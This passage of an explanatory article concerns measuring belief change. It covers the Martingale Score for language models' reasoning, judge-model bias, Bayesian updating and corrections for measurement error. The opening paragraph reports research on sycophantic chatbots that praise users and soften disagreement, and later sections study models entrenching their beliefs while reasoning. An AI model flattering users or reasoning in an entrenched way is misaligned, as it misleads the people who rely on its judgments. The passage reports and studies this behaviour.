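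Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 98% of the conversations with the no-position chatbot as sycophantic, and about 87% of the others. Its criteria included frequent praise and softened disagreement, so a chatbot could meet them while arguing against the participant. The researchers found no significant evidence that sycophancy changed how starting opinions related to final ones (p = 0.154). But only about 40 of the 452 conversations were classified as not sycophantic, which is too few for a sensitive test, and the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random.

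### A Martingale Score for language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the same regression to study how language models' stated beliefs change as they reason. They fit

final probability − starting probability = β₀ + β₁ × starting probability + error

and call the estimate of β₁ the Martingale Score. A score of 0.1 means that a belief starting at 80% changes by 6 percentage points more, in the upward direction, than one starting at 20%. The researchers interpret a positive score as entrenchment.

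They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in three domains. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept papers, based on their abstracts and reviews. Each model was given no special prompt, a prompt to think critically, or a prompt to "exclusively emphasize arguments in favor of your existing belief".

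That made 54 set-ups in which models wrote out their reasoning in steps (chain-of-thought). The score was positive in 51 of them, and significantly so in 48. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. These scores are for a single step, so the tendency could accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. When two copies of a model debated each other instead, 41 of 54 scores were positive, but only 6 of the 18 for forecasting were.

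The three negative chain-of-thought scores all came from paper review under the prompt to defend the existing belief, where a measure of entrenchment should have been highest. The scores may be negative because those models reached a near-certain answer so early that their later ratings could move only toward the middle.

He et al. also found that forecasting set-ups with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions. This supports using the score as a warning sign of poor reasoning. It is weaker support for using the score to measure entrenchment, because the comparison used absolute values, which treat positive and negative scores alike. They did not find the same relationship for paper review.

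### What the judge adds to the score

The probabilities in these regressions come from a judge, GPT-4o, which read each piece of reasoning. It was instructed to give its own probability, as an "independent third-party observer", before any of the reasoning and again after each step. The score therefore measures how a reader's belief changes while following the argument, which may differ from how the reasoning model's own answer changes.

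Independent errors in the ratings would push the score down, just as they do with human participants. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with those of another judge, DeepSeek V3, across nearly 25,000 ratings. If both judges were equally reliable and made independent errors, their reliability would be 0.78. With independent errors from step to step as well, the expected score for a model whose beliefs never changed would be −0.22. An observed score of 0.10 would then imply a true slope of

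(0.10 + 0.22) ÷ 0.78 ≈ 0.41

for every step. A belief 30 points above average would gain 12 points more than an average one at each step, and most chains would quickly reach 0 or 100. The errors are therefore unlikely to be independent. The judge rated all the steps in a single reply, so an unusually high rating for one step could easily carry over to the next.

Ordinary regression to the mean cannot explain the positive scores, because it makes scores negative. A judge that rates longer reasoning more extremely can explain them. If its ratings move 5% further from 50% with each added step, whatever the step contains, a model with unchanging beliefs gets a score of +0.05. Shifts of between 4% and 10% per step would reproduce all three domain averages.

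He and colleagues consider judge bias highly unlikely because the judges agreed. Two other language models had correlations of about 0.75 with GPT-4o, and two human evaluators had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, based on about 20 problems each. But judges who all become more extreme as the text grows will still agree about which beliefs are high and which low. A better check would add steps that contain no new argument, such as a restatement of the question, and have the judge rate each step in a separate conversation. The padded reasoning would be a control, since any positive score on the padding must come from the judge.

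Another approach uses the model's own probabilities. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the martingale property for a language model's successive predictions, given the answers it has already produced. This requires no outside judge, but it tests whether the model is consistent with itself rather than how it responds to evidence.

### When rational people's changes are predictable

The score takes its name from the martingale property of Bayesian beliefs:

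average final belief, given the starting belief = starting belief

Someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to make them more confident on average should already be more confident today, so their expected change in confidence should be zero. For example, average confidence stays flat in Batista and Griffiths's model of a sycophantic chatbot. This property holds when each kind of evidence arrives as often as the person's own beliefs predict, which is not the case in a population whose starting beliefs are miscalibrated.

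Suppose a forecaster gives each event in one set a 70% chance, and 85% of them happen. The forecaster gives each event in a second set a 30% chance, and 15% of them happen. The forecaster then sees evidence that shows which events happen. The average belief rises from 70% to 85% in the first set and falls from 30% to 15% in the second. These changes differ by 30 points and the starting beliefs differ by 40, so the Martingale Score is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The forecaster handled the evidence perfectly but had been too cautious at the start. An overconfident forecaster would get a negative score from equally good updating.

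The problem is worse in persuasion studies, because everyone rates the same claim and it is either true or false for all of them. A chatbot might present evidence that is four times as likely if a claim is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, a person who starts at 80% should fall to 50%, and a person who starts at 20% should fall to about 6%. The believer falls by 30 points and the sceptic by about 14, so the starting belief predicts the change even though both people update rationally.

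*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) develops tests of whether people change their minds more than the certainty they gain would justify. The standard version assumes that a person's starting belief matches the objective probability (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019 draft).

*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) examines what an observer can infer without assuming that people have correct expectations about the evidence. When there are finitely many possibilities and people rule none of them out, any pattern of final beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule under some set of expectations. He et al. cite this paper for the claim that the martingale property is the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality. The paper's main result is nearly the opposite, because Bayesian updating implies the property only if people also have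 correct beliefs about the evidence they will receive. In a later version, *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025), Molavi doubts that researchers can test Bayesian updating at all in many settings.

A nonzero score can still reveal a mistake, since wrong expectations are mistakes too, but it does not identify which one. Augenblick and Rabin show that confirmation bias and underreaction to evidence both make beliefs move too little for the certainty gained, which corresponds to a positive slope when beliefs are spread evenly around 50%. For example, suppose people start with correct beliefs of 80% or 20% and treat a source that is right 75% of the time as if it were right only 60% of the time. Their average beliefs become 81.2% and 18.8%, which gives a Martingale Score of about 0.04, even though they gave too little weight to all the evidence, whether or not it supported their side.

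Human forecasters showed the reverse pattern. Among more than 3,000 people predicting geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than the gain in certainty justified, which means beliefs tended to return toward 50%. Either overreaction to news or large random errors in the forecasts could cause this. The researchers suggest treating errors that large as irrational too. A study of persuasion has to separate overreaction from random error, because an erratic rating is not evidence that a chatbot changed someone's mind.

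People may also respond differently to the same evidence because some hold their starting belief more firmly. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, showed participants a grid of black and white squares for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds, and asked how likely a randomly chosen square was to be white. Participants then received a clue about the square's colour. After the brief view, they were less confident in their first estimate and gave more weight to the clue. Everyone did the brief version first, so practice could have contributed to the difference. If firmness has the same effect on opinions, and people with extreme views hold them more firmly, a chatbot could move moderates more than extremists even if nobody favours evidence for their own side.

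### Correcting for error in the starting belief

Comparing the arms of a randomised study shows whether a chatbot pushed views further apart, whatever the reason, but underestimates the size of the effect. Several corrections aim to recover the true slope, γ, and each needs additional information. In the earlier example, the starting ratings have a variance of 400, of which 80 is measurement error, and the slope in the treated arm is −0.12 although γ is 0.1.

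The simplest correction adds 1 to the slope, divides by the reliability and subtracts 1:

γ = (1 − 0.12) ÷ 0.8 − 1 = 0.10

This assumes independent errors and a known reliability. If the researcher wrongly used a reliability of 0.9, the answer would be −0.02, so a modest mistake can reverse the sign.

Blomqvist's correction uses the error variance instead. If λ is the error variance divided by the variance of the starting ratings,

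γ = (slope + λ) ÷ (1 − λ) = (−0.12 + 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.10

Correcting with an error variance is algebraically equivalent to correcting with a reliability, but an error variance is safer to borrow from another study. In simulations, *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* found that Blomqvist's method works well with two measurements and an accurate error variance. For more than two measurements, the paper recommends a model that estimates each person's starting level and rate of change. That model assumes steady change over time, so it suits slow trends better than a sudden change after a ten-minute chat.

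A researcher who asked two questions about the starting belief can avoid assuming a reliability. The second answer, W, serves as an instrument, a variable that helps isolate the part of X that reflects true belief. The estimate is

γ = covariance of (Y − X) and W ÷ covariance of X and W

If W's error is independent of the errors in X and Y, both covariances depend only on true beliefs. In the example they are 32 and 320, so their ratio is 0.10. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) developed techniques for repeated measurements of this kind and applied them to surveys of Caltech students. Accounting for measurement error substantially changed the results of three classic experiments.

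The instrument makes the estimate less precise. If X and W have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is roughly a quarter larger than in an ordinary regression. Dong and Millimet (2023), in *Embrace the Noise*, argue that this loss of precision sometimes makes it reasonable to ignore measurement error. That works for a study that needs only a rough estimate, but a test for entrenchment depends on the sign of the estimate, which measurement error can reverse.

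Oldham's method needs no extra data. It correlates the change with the average of the two ratings instead of with the first rating. If the errors are equally large both times, noise alone gives a correlation of zero. A positive correlation means the final ratings are more spread out than the starting ones. In the example, the correlation is 0.13, which has the right sign.

But final ratings also spread out when people change by different amounts for reasons unrelated to their starting beliefs. If γ were zero and these individual changes had a standard deviation of 8 points, Oldham's correlation would be 0.11, almost the same as with real divergence. The control arm in the feminism experiment has the same ambiguity. Its standard deviations give an Oldham correlation of 0.24, but changes of the observed size would produce about 0.18 even if they were unrelated to the starting ratings. Oldham's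 method also fails when a study admits only people above a cutoff, because the cutoff narrows the starting ratings but not the final ones.

Latent-variable models treat the true beliefs before and after the conversation as unobserved quantities and estimate them from several questions asked both times. Unlike the simpler corrections, they can allow a question's errors to be correlated across the two times it is asked. But the researcher has to assume that each question measures the belief the same way before and after the conversation. A conversation that changes what people understand by "feminism" would violate that assumption.

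For a randomised study with two starting questions, the most useful approach is to apply the instrument in each arm and compare the results. This approach also solves the problem of unequal forgetting if memory preserves only the error specific to X, because that error is unrelated to W.

Error from a mood that affects the answers to both starting questions is harder to remove. Suppose half of the error variance comes from a mood that has passed by the final rating. The instrument then gives estimated slopes of −0.02 in the chatbot arm and −0.11 in the control arm, when the true slopes are 0.10 and 0. The difference between the arms is still +0.09, close to the true 0.10.
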